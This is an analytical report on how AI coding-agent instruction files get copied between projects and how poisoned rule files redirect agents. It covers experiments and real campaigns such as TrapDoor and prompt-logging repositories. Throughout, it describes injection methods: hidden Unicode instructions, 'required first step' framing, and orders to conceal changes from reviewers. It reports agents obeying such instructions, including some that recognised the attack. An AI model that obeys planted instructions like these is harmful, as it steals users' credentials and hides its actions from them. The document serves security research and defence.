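The pair has no shared paragraph because each rule is shorter than 80 characters. The whole list would be long enough if it counted as one paragraph, but it would not match because two lines were edited. Even an exact match would count only if a third owner had the same text.

For near-duplicates, the census uses MinHash, a quick way to estimate how much two texts overlap. The program cuts each text into small pieces and estimates this ratio:

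similarity = pieces found in both texts ÷ different pieces in the two texts together

If whole rules are compared, the example has seven distinct rules, three of them shared, so the similarity is 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43. Comparing shorter pieces, such as sequences of a few words, would give a somewhat different value. A copied file must stay almost unchanged to reach 0.8, which helps explain why only 1.0 per cent of the sets did.

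Projects can also all share a paragraph when few of their lines are duplicates. Suppose three projects have instruction files of 300 lines each and share only one paragraph of 100 characters, written on a single line. Only 3 of the 900 lines, or 0.3 per cent, are duplicates, but all three projects have a shared paragraph. The two published figures therefore cannot be converted into each other. Jiang and Nam do not give the number of repositories with at least one duplicated line, and Zarzycki does not give the share of text that is duplicated.

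The samples also differ. TypeScript was the main language of 51 per cent of the repositories in Jiang and Nam's study, but of only about 27 per cent of those with an instruction file in the census. The earlier sample could plausibly contain more copying, because public collections offer many templates for TypeScript projects and the best-known collections began with Cursor rules. Jiang and Nam collected their data in 2025, when developers had little experience of writing such files. By October 2026, developers could more easily have an agent write a first version. Copying may have declined between the two studies, but showing that would require applying the same measure to both sets of files.

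Counts of shared lines are more relevant to the spread of poisoned instructions, because a single short line can be enough to redirect an agent, but they also include many harmless coincidences. Shared paragraphs of 80 characters or more are much less likely to arise by chance, so the 3.4 per cent figure is a cautious estimate of how many popular projects share longer passages. It misses projects that copied only a few short rules.

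### How much copied text survives later edits

Most instruction sets in the census (81.8 per cent) changed after they were created. Zarzycki found that developers edited sets with a generator signature about as often as the rest (82.4 versus 81.7 per cent), so they do not seem to treat generated files as finished.

Other samples show less editing. Sun and colleagues found that 67.3 per cent of .cursorrules files never changed after creation. In the 83 projects that Cai and colleagues studied, developers modified 117 of 325 rule files, or 36 per cent. These projects were mostly small, and about half had a single contributor. The census, by contrast, covers active projects with many users, and it counts a change to either of two files as a change to the set. A template pasted into a small project is thus more likely to stay unchanged.

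Edits to a rules file may leave the copied text unchanged. Half of the commits that modified a .cursorrules file changed fewer than ten lines. Cai and colleagues examined 1,540 rule changes, of which 296 (19 per cent) were deletions. They also surveyed 99 developers, and 78 per cent said they modified rules to correct the AI's errors. The developers typically added a prohibition and left the existing rules alone.

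Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced the lifetimes of 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public repositories. A program split each version of a file into instructions and matched them with those in the next version, allowing for small changes of wording. The number of instructions in the average file more than tripled over its history. Developers removed about one in six instructions individually, and about a third disappeared in rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least 75 per cent of a file's instructions. About half remained at the end of the recorded history.

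The longer an instruction has been in a file, the less likely anyone is to delete it individually. Chakrabarti fitted this curve to the data:

h(a) = 0.072 × e^(−0.222a)

Here *a* is the instruction's age, counted in commits that touch the file, and *h(a)* is the chance that somebody deletes it at that commit. The chance is about 6 per cent at the first commit after the one that added the instruction and below 1 per cent at the tenth. If the curve holds, about three quarters of instructions are never deleted individually and disappear, if at all, only when somebody rewrites the file.

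Chakrabarti's explanation is that developers forget why they added an instruction and are afraid that removing it will break something. Two findings support this. People deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, and only 0.9 per cent of instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". The data do not distinguish copied instructions from original ones, but if the explanation is right, copied lines should be particularly hard to remove, since the developer who pasted them may never have known why each one was there. However, a developer who has just pasted a long template may read through it once and delete whatever doesn't fit. A poisoned line would survive that check if it looked useful or if the developer skimmed it.

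Growth also makes old copies harder to detect. Suppose a developer starts a file with a 20-line template and the file grows by 226 per cent, the average that Chakrabarti found. The copied lines now make up 31 per cent of a file of about 65 lines. A comparison of whole files would no longer identify it as a copy of the template, although the agent still loads every copied line.

A rewrite removes more, but the removed text can still return. In 60 per cent of cases where developers re-added an instruction, a rewrite had removed the earlier version. The developers had presumably missed a useful rule. Nobody would miss a poisoned instruction, but it could return if someone restored a whole passage from an old version.

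### Where the shared text came from

Neither study can establish from the shared text alone which project copied from which. If the same paragraph appears in two repositories, one may have copied from the other, or both may have used a template that is in neither sample. Dates help only partly, because the oldest copy in a sample may come from an older source, such as a website or a private project.

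Two projects can also have the same text without anyone copying it. Agents now write many instruction files, and the same model may give similar advice to different developers. Jiang and Nam found a few files that still contained a chatbot's introductory remarks. In the census, 17.7 per cent of the sets began with a commit that carried an AI agent's signature, and 36.4 per cent had such a commit later in their history. The signatures do not show which lines the agent wrote, but they make a shared sentence weaker evidence that somebody copied it from a public collection.

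### Copying outside the two samples

Leaving out forks, exact duplicates and templates makes sense for a study of what developers write, but it lowers the measured amount of copying. The figures also exclude text that never enters the repository, such as rules loaded from a web address or set in a company's dashboard.

No study has measured duplication in private repositories or across the many small public ones. Sun and colleagues collected files from mostly small projects but did not compare the texts. Their data on how the files were added offer some indirect evidence of copying. Of the commits that added a .cursorrules file, 60.7 per cent changed more than ten files, and only 14.9 per cent added the rules alone. About 41 per cent of the files appeared within a day of the repository's creation. Rules that came with a starter project would produce this pattern, but so would a developer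 uploading a finished project in a single commit.

The census also leaves out instruction files in subfolders, and its duplication figures do not cover Cursor rules or Copilot's instructions. Jiang and Nam removed code blocks before classifying the text, so their count of duplicates probably leaves out code blocks too. Developers often put commands for the agent in these blocks, so a malicious command copied between projects this way could be missing from the 28.7 per cent, even where the sentences around it were counted.

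## Experiments with poisoned and ordinary rule templates

A poisoned line in a copied template does harm only if an agent acts on it. Pillar Security showed in March 2025 that agents can do so, and several research groups have since measured how often different agents follow such instructions. Others have tested whether ordinary instruction files help agents, which determines how much a project loses by not copying one.

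### The Rules File Backdoor demonstration

Karliner wrote a Cursor rule file that appeared to contain only a line of advice about HTML but also held an instruction in hidden Unicode characters. When Karliner asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, the page loaded a script from an outside website, and the agent did not mention the script in its reply. A second recording showed the same attack on GitHub Copilot. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the hidden text presented the script as a security measure required by company policy.

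Pillar named the attack the Rules File Backdoor and presented it as a threat to the software supply chain, the many outside components that go into a program. The recordings show only that each of two popular products, at least once, followed a hidden instruction in a rule file and changed the code it wrote. Karliner doesn't report how many attempts this took, so the demonstration gives no success rate.

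The claim that one compromised file could affect many projects is an inference from how developers share these files. Pillar did not report publishing a poisoned template, counting how many people copied it, or following a copy into a fork. The demonstration also does not show whether the owner of a fork would run an agent there without noticing the poisoned text.

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained that position on 8 March after Pillar sent a more detailed demonstration. Pillar reported the problem to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

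Cursor's reply makes users responsible for the rule file, where they cannot find hidden characters just by reading. GitHub's reply makes them responsible for the generated code, where the script added in Pillar's example was visible. A careful developer could have caught it on a single web page, but less easily in a change to forty files. Code review also comes too late if the poisoned instruction makes the agent run a command immediately.

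MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, includes the demonstration in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A copy of the entry, PromptRiskDB's *Rules File Backdoor*, is labelled "Exercise" and links to no registered software vulnerability. According to the entry, the researchers "could have uploaded" the file to GitHub or cursor.directory, and it "may survive project forking". The next steps describe in the past tense how users pulled the poisoned file and developers unknowingly worked with a compromised assistant. These steps are part of a scenario built around Pillar's demonstration, though a reader who missed the label could take them for the record of a real incident.

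### How AIShellJack tested poisoned templates

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 2,826 automated tests with a program called AIShellJack. The program opens a project containing a poisoned rule file, gives the coding agent an ordinary task and records the terminal commands the agent runs.

Liu and colleagues based their poisoned files on five real templates from awesome-cursorrules, one of the public collections to which Jiang and Nam had traced copied lines. The templates cover TypeScript applications built on language models, machine learning in Python, C++, browser extensions and Python web development. For each template, they searched GitHub for matching projects of at most one megabyte and chose the one with the most stars. The chosen projects were small by professional standards, with between 1,400 and 10,000 lines of code.

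Liu and colleagues added one of 314 payloads to each template. Each payload describes a harmful action taken from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library for testing whether security software detects attacks. The payloads cover 70 techniques, such as searching for stored passwords or creating a new user account. The researchers removed openly criminal words from the descriptions and inserted each one into the same wording, which presented the action as a required first step for debugging. They used no hidden characters. In most cases, the agent had to work out the command from the description.

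The tests used Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, both from mid-2025. Cursor ran on all five projects in its automatic mode, which selects a model for the user. On the TypeScript project, the researchers also tried Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both editors, making nine combinations of 314 tests each. The agent had 180 seconds to refactor the project (reorganise its code) according to the rules. Both editors could run commands without asking for permission, and each test ran only once.

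AIShellJack compared the expected command with those the agent ran to determine whether an attack had succeeded. It split the commands into parts and treated equivalents, such as two different download tools, as matches. An attack could count as successful without finishing, because it needed only a fifth of the expected parts to appear, or one matching part that did more than prepare the environment.

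Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 339 results by hand. They found that the program had identified successful attacks with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and that 89.6 per cent of the successful attacks had carried out the whole harmful action. However, the study reports no runs with the clean templates, so readers cannot tell how many apparent successes were ordinary work. Agents often list or search files during normal work, and some payloads call for similar actions. In the TypeScript project, the agent used the file-search command `find` 35 times, although only eight payloads called for it.

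### What the tests found

In Cursor's automatic mode, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9 to 84.1 per cent across the five projects. The study also reports an execution rate, the share of tests in which the agent ran any terminal command. The figures below show the difference between the two rates for the TypeScript project. The shares come from the study, and the numbers of tests are calculated from them.

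| Outcome in the TypeScript project, Cursor's automatic mode | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran a command that matched the attack | 262 | 83.4% |
| The agent ran only harmless commands | 14 | 4.5% |
| The agent ran no commands | 38 | 12.1% |
| Total | 314 | 100% |

The execution rate is (262 + 14) ÷ 314, or 87.9 per cent, and the attack success rate is 262 ÷ 314, or 83.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues at one point describe the 83.4 per cent as a share of the tests in which the agent ran something, but their breakdown of outcomes shows it is a share of all 314 tests.

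Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same execution rate on this project, 88.5 per cent, but an attack success rate of just 41.1 per cent. In 44.9 per cent of the tests, it ran only harmless commands. An agent that often uses the terminal therefore does not necessarily follow the instructions in a poisoned file.

On the TypeScript project, the attack success rate ranged from 41.1 per cent for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4 per cent for Cursor's automatic mode. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate was 52.2 per cent in Copilot and 69.1 per cent in Cursor. The study reports both 73.9 and 76.8 per cent for Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and either figure is more than 30 points above Copilot's result with that model. The program around the model, including its system prompt and the way it presents the rule file, evidently made a large difference.

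Success also depended on what the payload asked for. In Cursor's automatic mode, 91.1 per cent of attempts to gather information about the computer succeeded, as did 68.2 per cent of attempts to obtain passwords or keys. Attempts to send data out succeeded in 55.6 per cent of tests, but that category had only nine payloads.

Liu and colleagues then varied the wording for 20 of the payloads. Changing the developer's request had little effect, and 15 to 19 of the attacks succeeded with each version, including versions that never mentioned the rule file. The text around the payload mattered much more. When it no longer made the action compulsory, one version of the poisoned text succeeded in none of 20 tests and another in one. In these tests, then, an attacker couldn't rely on a casual extra line in a template. The text that worked was conspicuous enough that a developer who read the template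 before pasting it would have had a good chance of noticing it.

Another variation targeted developers who do not let an agent run commands freely. The poisoned file instructed the agent to write the harmful commands into the project's source code. The resulting file contained them in 277 of 314 tests (88.2 per cent). The commands would run the next time the developer ran the program, without a request to approve a terminal command, though the developer might still catch them in review.

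### Tests on newer models

AIShellJack's rates are for software from 2025. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restates the earlier results for the same versions of Cursor and Copilot and adds no new tests.

The closest later experiment, reported in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), uses a different attack. The researchers poisoned instruction files so that the agent would replace a well-known Python package with one controlled by the attacker. The replacements worked like the originals but also printed a message to show that the attack had succeeded. The researchers hosted them on a private server because publishing them on the public registry would have put real users at risk.

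Wang and colleagues used a program to write the final instruction. It tried many wordings on a substitute agent, prompted a language model to explain why the weaker ones had failed, and kept improving the best. This took 24 to 30 hours on one or two graphics cards and required no access to the victim's agent. Across five open models in the agent program OpenHands, the resulting text made the agent import the attacker's package in 79.3 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 15.0 per cent for a hand-written attack from earlier research. The high rates in this study therefore apply to an attacker who prepares carefully, and are a weaker guide to what a hastily written instruction would achieve.

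The optimised text also worked on commercial products that had not been used to prepare it. Rates in Cursor's automatic mode ranged from 69 to 98 per cent, depending on the package. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant product tested, at 31 to 59 per cent. Rates for GPT-5.5 in OpenHands ranged from 39 per cent for NumPy to 98 per cent for pandas, two packages for working with data.

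Newer and more capable models were not generally safer. When Wang and colleagues changed the model but kept the agent program the same, the models that were better at the coding tasks also obeyed the poisoned file more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models follow instructions more faithfully, including hostile ones. The result for Claude Code suggests the opposite, but the study tested Sonnet 4.6 only in that program, so it cannot show whether the model or the program was responsible.

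A closer look at Claude Code shows how fragile some of its resistance was. Wang and colleagues followed all 87 tasks in which the poisoned file targeted NumPy:

| What the agent did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Used the attacker's package | 27 |
| Started to use it, then returned to NumPy when the import failed | 33 |
| Recognised the instruction as suspicious and refused | 16 |
| Used NumPy without mentioning the instruction | 11 |

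The agent initially obeyed in 60 of 87 tasks, or 69 per cent. In 33 of those 60, it changed course only because the package was not installed. The resulting error would not have occurred on a machine where a colleague or an earlier session had already installed the package. In three of the 27 successful attacks, the agent recognised the instruction as an attack and complied anyway.

The attack was much weaker in larger projects, with a rate of 18.6 per cent on 43 tasks that required changes across several files of an existing project. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the surrounding code, which makes the poisoned text a smaller part of what the model reads. In the input they analysed in detail, the poisoned text made up 139 of the instruction file's 475 tokens, or 29 per cent. The median instruction set in Zarzycki's census was longer, at 818 words, so a poisoned passage of the same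 length would be a much smaller part of it. The text's position within the file mattered less, with average rates of 83 per cent at the beginning, 74 in the middle and 77 at the end.

The two studies do not settle whether the danger has grown or shrunk since 2025. They overlap only in Cursor's automatic mode, where success rates were 66.9 to 84.1 per cent in the first study and 69 to 98 per cent in the second. But the attacks had different goals, one to make the agent import an unfamiliar package and the other to make it search a computer for passwords, and the later attack used optimised text. The model may also have changed between the studies. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a study of poisoned setup instructions, warns that vendors update the models behind their services without changing the names.

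Several experiments from 2026 tested skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Developers download skills from strangers, as they do rule templates. In *Skill-Inject* (2026), attacks succeeded in more than 65 per cent of cases against each of three OpenAI coding models (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and GPT-5.2-Codex) and in 41 to 52 per cent against Anthropic's Claude models. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) reports much lower figures from 1,070 poisoned skills. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 directly executed the payload in 2.3 per cent of cases. GLM-4.7 did so in 2.4 per cent of cases in Claude Code and 27.1 per cent in OpenHands, which again shows how much the surrounding program matters.

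Two other studies tested hostile text in material that an agent has less reason to trust than its own instructions, and most of the attacks failed. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) collected 43 real attacks hidden in GitHub issues and pull requests and replayed them on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them, and the other four carried out none. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 2.51 per cent of all conversations that participants started in coding scenarios, including those they abandoned, ended in a successful attack.

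| Trial | Where the hostile text was | Agent or model | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Rule file | Cursor, automatic mode | Running at least part of a harmful command | 67–84% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Rule file | Copilot with two models | The same | 41–52% |
| Wang and colleagues | Instruction file | Cursor, automatic mode | Importing the attacker's package | 69–98% |
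| Wang and colleagues | Instruction file | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | The same | 31–59% |
| *Skill-Inject* | Skill | Claude models | Carrying out the added instruction | 41–52% |
| *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks* | Skill | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Executing the payload directly | 2.3% |
| Nakibly and Babo | Issues and pull requests | Five models | Carrying out the attack | 19% for one, 0% for four |

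None of the 2026 trials repeats AIShellJack's test of harmful commands in a rule file on current versions of Cursor or Copilot, so the current success rate of that attack is unknown. Wang and colleagues show that poisoned instruction files can still redirect recent agents. The low success rates of attacks through issues and pull requests should not reassure a developer who pastes a template into AGENTS.md, because the agent treats that file as guidance from the project's own team.

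### Why an attack success rate does not measure spread

In all the tests of instruction files described here, the researchers put the poisoned text into the project themselves and measured whether the agent obeyed it. They did not measure how many developers would choose the template, keep the poisoned line when adapting it, or notice the line during review.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of poisoned repositories, separates two of the steps involved. It records how often the agent read the poisoned file and how often the attack succeeded in those cases. If an attack can work only when the agent reads the file, then

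attack success rate = share of runs in which the agent reads the file × success rate in those runs

Suppose an agent reads a poisoned file in 60 of 100 runs and obeys it in 30 of those 60. The attack success rate is 30 per cent, but the agent obeyed the file half of the time when it read it. An agent usually reads an instruction file in the project's top folder in nearly every run, because the agent program loads the file automatically. How often it reads a file in a subfolder depends on the task.

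The experiments give some indication of how often agents obey a poisoned line. Estimating harm across many projects also requires other information, especially the number of projects that copied the template and kept the line, which the experiments do not measure. If 200 projects kept it and agents obeyed in 31 per cent of them, 62 projects would be harmed. At 84 per cent, 168 would be.

Even the percentage is a poor guide over time, because an instruction file loads again in every session. Suppose an agent obeys a poisoned instruction in only 5 per cent of sessions, and that the sessions are independent. The chance that it obeys at least once in 20 sessions is

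1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. Real sessions are not independent, since the same model reads the same file each time, and an agent that refuses once may go on refusing. It may also warn the developer, who can then delete the line. AIShellJack ran each test once and so cannot show how consistent the agents were. Still, for an attack that needs to succeed only once, such as stealing a password, a low rate per session can mean a high risk per project.

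In *Beyond the Payload*, attacks succeeded most often when the developer had asked the agent to run the tests, and the agent was then also least likely to raise an alarm. This held for all four combinations of agent and model in the study. Running tests is among the most common requests in instruction files, so a project's ordinary work may create the most favourable conditions for an attack.

To measure spread, researchers could publish a useful template containing a harmless but distinctive sentence and count the public projects in which it later appeared. None of these trials did so. Such a study would not need a working attack, but researchers would have to decide whether to tell developers that they were taking part.

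### What a project gives up by not copying a template

Trials of ordinary instruction files have produced mixed results. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that the files did little to increase the share of tasks agents completed and made runs more expensive. Lulla and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* that agents worked faster and produced less output when a project had an AGENTS.md file. The results are compatible because the studies used different tasks and Lulla and colleagues mainly measured efficiency.

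Zhang and colleagues' *Do Agent Rules Shape or Distort?* (2026) comes closest to the question of copying templates. It found that rules improved an agent's results, but randomly chosen rules helped as much as carefully selected ones. If this holds more widely, a developer gains little from searching a public collection for the best template. A few lines written for the project would probably work as well, and the developer would know where each one came from.

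However, benchmarks of this kind mostly check whether the code works. A team may want a template for other reasons, such as keeping its code style consistent, even if the agent fixes no more bugs. Specific, current information can also improve results. In Vercel's test of the Next.js block, agents that had the framework's up-to-date documentation passed every task. A project that refuses all shared text would lose that benefit too, unless its developers pointed the agent to the documentation themselves.

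Copied information can also do harm without an attacker. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports on trials with Claude Code and with Codex running GPT-6 Sol, in which the agents followed outdated instruction files even when the project's code contradicted them. A snapshot copy of a template becomes outdated when the technology it describes changes. The finding also suggests that an agent will not reliably use the code to correct a false statement in its instructions.

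A developer who tries several templates and keeps the one with the best results can easily end up with a poisoned one. An attacker can take the most successful template in a collection and add one instruction, leaving all the useful advice in place. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, the attack produced working programs that used the attacker's package in 67.7 per cent of the tasks where the agent's normal code also worked. Someone who judged the template by whether the program ran would not have noticed the attack. And if random rules help as much as curated ones, good results are very weak evidence of what a template contains.

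A better test would look at what the agent does besides completing the task. A developer could run the agent in an isolated environment with and without the new template, then compare the commands it ran and the packages it added. This would probably have exposed many of AIShellJack's attacks, which used instructions to act before doing any other work. It would miss an instruction that applies only in a situation the trial doesn't include, such as work on a login page.

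Automatic detectors are another option, but they have trouble distinguishing poisoned rule files from clean ones. Wang and colleagues took 100 clean rule files from awesome-cursorrules, made a poisoned copy of each and tested five detectors on all 200. One detector missed every poisoned file. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to classify files, missed 20 per cent of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged 34 per cent of the clean ones. Even clean rule files consist largely of instructions to a model, which is what detectors of injected instructions are designed to find.

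The most balanced detector, PIShield, missed 21 per cent of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the clean ones. At those rates, in a public collection of 1,000 templates, 10 of them poisoned, PIShield would find about 8 poisoned templates and wrongly flag about 109 of the 990 clean ones. The maintainers would have to read about 117 templates to find the 8, and two poisoned ones would remain in the collection.

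## Campaigns that planted instruction files

By May 2026, fourteen months after Pillar Security's demonstration, attackers were using poisoned instruction files in real campaigns. They distributed the files with malicious packages, offered them to well-known open-source projects and published them in repositories. Researchers have documented many of the planted files but know much less about what agents did after loading them.

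### The TrapDoor packages

In May 2026, Socket, a company that checks software packages for malware, disclosed a campaign it calls TrapDoor. The attackers published malicious packages on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the public registries for JavaScript, Python and Rust. They chose names, such as `eth-security-auditor` and `prompt-engineering-toolkit`, that would appeal to developers working on cryptocurrency or AI. According to The Hacker News (2026), the packages collected crypto wallets, cloud credentials, browser data and SSH keys, which give access to servers. Several npm packages shared a program that also checked whether AWS and GitHub tokens were valid.

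Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* describes how the campaign also spread .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md files. The instructions in them were written in invisible Unicode characters, as in Pillar's demonstration.

Phoenix Security breaks the packages down by registry:

| Registry | Packages | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| npm | 21 | 335 |
| PyPI | 7 | 10 |
| Crates.io | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 34 | 351 |

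However, Phoenix Security puts the total at 384 versions, 33 more than its own breakdown adds up to, and The Hacker News gives "over 384". The attackers published in waves, so the breakdown may be older than the total. Neither number measures how many people were affected, because an attacker can publish any number of versions of a package that nobody installs. The npm packages had 16 versions each on average.

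The accounts also give different dates for the start of the campaign. Corgea, another security company, names `eth-security-auditor` as the earliest package and dates its upload to 22 May at 20:20:18 UTC, which matches The Hacker News. Phoenix Security dates the "earliest artifact" to 19 May, which may refer to something other than a package that the attackers prepared three days earlier. 22 May is the better-supported date for the packages. Socket published its findings on 24 May, when the packages had been online for about two days.

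The evidence shows that the attackers planted instruction files, but not that any agent followed them. Even a confirmed theft from an infected machine would not show that an agent had done so, because the ordinary code in the packages was already collecting the same credentials. OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, goes beyond this evidence in attributing the thefts to prompt injection against Claude and Cursor.

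### Why a malicious package would plant an instruction file

A malicious package can already run code on the developer's machine, but an instruction file can also get the coding agent to change the developer's program and hide the change from reviewers. NVIDIA's security team demonstrated this in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They wrote a malicious Go library that checked whether it was running inside Codex. If so, it created an AGENTS.md file telling Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary for human reviewers. Codex followed both instructions.

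NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI, which concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. This is reasonable for the machine that runs the package, since the library could have edited the program itself. But when the agent makes the edit, the developer receives it as part of the work they requested, with a summary they have reason to trust.

An instruction file can also outlast the package that created it. If the developer commits a planted CLAUDE.md, colleagues who never installed the package will load it too, so the attack could spread beyond the first machine. It is not known whether this happened with any of the TrapDoor files.

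### Pull requests to six popular projects

The TrapDoor attackers also tried to get a poisoned file into repositories that many developers trust. According to Phoenix Security, they opened pull requests on these projects:

- LangChain and LlamaIndex, two libraries for building applications on language models
- Langflow, a visual editor for such applications
- MetaGPT, a framework in which several agents work together
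- OpenHands, the agent program that Wang and colleagues used in their experiments
- browser-use, a library that lets agents operate a web browser

The pull requests were titled "docs: add .cursorrules with dev standards and build verification". Maintainers of AI projects would not have found such a contribution strange in 2026. The phrase "build verification" also gave an innocent reason for an agent to run commands.

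Each proposed file pointed to a configuration file on a GitHub-hosted website whose address suggested security advice for decentralised finance. If agents fetched that configuration, the attackers could change what the agents received even after a maintainer had reviewed and merged the pull request. Anyone who copied the .cursorrules file into another project would have copied the live link too. GitHub could have cut off the remote instructions for all such copies by taking down one page.

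GitHub showed its warning about hidden text on the proposed files, but the warning does not prevent a merge. It also does not protect against a file that a package writes onto a developer's computer, unless someone later views that file on GitHub.

Phoenix Security lists the six repositories as confirmed targets, which establishes that the pull requests existed. There is no known confirmation that any project merged one or that an agent followed the proposed file.

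A merge would have exposed fewer people than the popularity of these projects suggests. Most users of LangChain install it as a package, which normally doesn't include the instruction files from its repository. The people at risk would have been those who cloned or forked the repository and opened it in Cursor, mainly contributors. But some contributors have access to the project's code and release process, so an attacker who stole credentials from one of them could have reached all the package's users. Other projects might also have copied the rules, as Papermark copied trigger.dev's.

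### Whether TrapDoor was the first campaign of its kind

Phoenix Security describes the campaign's use of .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md as novel. Attackers had already combined packages with AI tools in August 2025, when they published malicious versions of Nx's packages. The code in these versions started AI command-line tools on the victim's machine and directly passed them a prompt to search for wallets and keys, without using an instruction file.

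A Python package from November 2025 claimed to log a developer's prompts but also searched for hidden instructions and executed them, according to a public malware record reproduced in Hacktron's *chat-prompt-logger @1.0.12*. Because the package executed the instructions itself, the attack did not depend on persuading a coding agent.

Google's researchers found two relevant files from the months before TrapDoor. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes one, a task file in the `.cursor` folder of a supposed coding challenge. It was submitted on 19 March 2026 to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. When a developer opened the project in an editor, the task file downloaded and ran code from a GitHub page. An analyst confirmed that the file was malicious, and the code it fetched resembled code from campaigns that lure IT professionals with fake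 technical tests and are often attributed to North Korea. The attack relied on the editor's automation and did not require a model to follow written advice.

The other file was a skill with instructions to send API keys, tokens and configuration files to an outside address. It contained the label "maintenance" for this task and advice to the model not to mention it to the user. By 12 May the skill had been active and undetected for nearly two months, so it was older than the TrapDoor packages. But a file can reach VirusTotal without anyone having loaded it into an agent, and Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra do not identify a victim.

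TrapDoor was therefore not the first package attack to exploit AI tools, nor the first known attempt to steal credentials through written instructions to an agent. It may have been the first campaign to distribute poisoned project instruction files through several package registries and offer them to popular repositories at the same time. None of the earlier cases contradicts this narrower claim, but it would be hard to prove because malware scanners have traditionally searched for malicious code and could easily have missed instructions written in English in an older package.

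### Repositories that copied developers' prompts

In August 2026, reports described a repository containing a complete web application and the files needed to run it on AWS. Its README was harmless, but its .cursorrules and Copilot instructions directed the agent to run a command before every answer and not to tell the user. The command copied the user's prompt to a database hosted by Supabase.

The story probably originated with Mitiga, a security company. Mitiga Labs' *PromptLogger* presents six cases from public repositories, one of which contained deployment files and rules that silently ran a command before every response. The report also lists Supabase among the places where the data went. Earlier, on 15 June, Mitiga's *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026) announced a live case of prompt theft and promised a separate report about it.

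Prompts are valuable to an attacker because developers describe unreleased products in them and sometimes paste in passwords or customer data. Conventional security software has little to find, because the attack installs no malicious program and the command looks like any other that the agent might run.

A developer could also create such a file innocently, by setting up an agent to log their own prompts and then publishing the repository without removing the instruction. The instruction not to tell the user counts against this explanation, although a developer might add it to keep the answers short. Who owns the database would be better evidence of intent than the file's wording.

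Whatever the intent, this is the closest known case to a poisoned starter. Mitiga considers spread through a popular template the most valuable outcome for an attacker, but this is its assessment of likely impact, and it did not measure how far any of the files had spread.

Mitiga found the live case while scanning more than 50,000 files from over 7,000 public repositories between April and June 2026. Dividing the known cases by these totals would not give a meaningful rate, because the collection also included hostile files that Mitiga had generated to improve its scanner. Mitiga did not assess whether anyone had exploited the files it found. It launched the scanner in the same article, so it had a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem, even though the scanner is free.

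Many of the problems Mitiga found came from carelessness rather than hostility. They included more than 1,230 API keys and access tokens left in configuration files, and settings that let agents act without approval. Mitiga warns that some of the flagged settings are deliberate choices in trusted environments.

Mitiga and Google also found settings files that send Claude Code's requests to an outside server instead of Anthropic's. The server's operator can read the conversation, including any source code in it, and could alter the replies. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra investigated one such service and found no verifiable legal entity behind it and no way to pay except in cryptocurrency through outside marketplaces. That is suspicious, but developers may knowingly choose such a service because it is cheap. The setting would be an attack on someone who cloned the project without knowing the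 setting was there.

### A planted AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). The file looked like a set of engineering guidelines but told Codex to install `function-color`, a malicious npm package. According to Forever, its software stopped the agent before any code ran. This suggests that an agent had begun to act on the file, which would make this the closest to a confirmed case of an agent following planted instructions outside a laboratory. However, the evidence comes from Forever, which sells the protection software.

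Forever could not determine how the file had reached the computer. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that a website can save a file to Downloads without a click or permission. A website is therefore a plausible source, but the customer or another program could also have put the file there. Codex ignores an AGENTS.md in a folder it does not trust, so it would follow the file only if the user had worked in the Downloads folder before.

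The file was 13 KB, or about 2,000 English words, well under Codex's default limit for instruction files. Its length and dull tone helped the attack, since Codex refused a short request to install the package.

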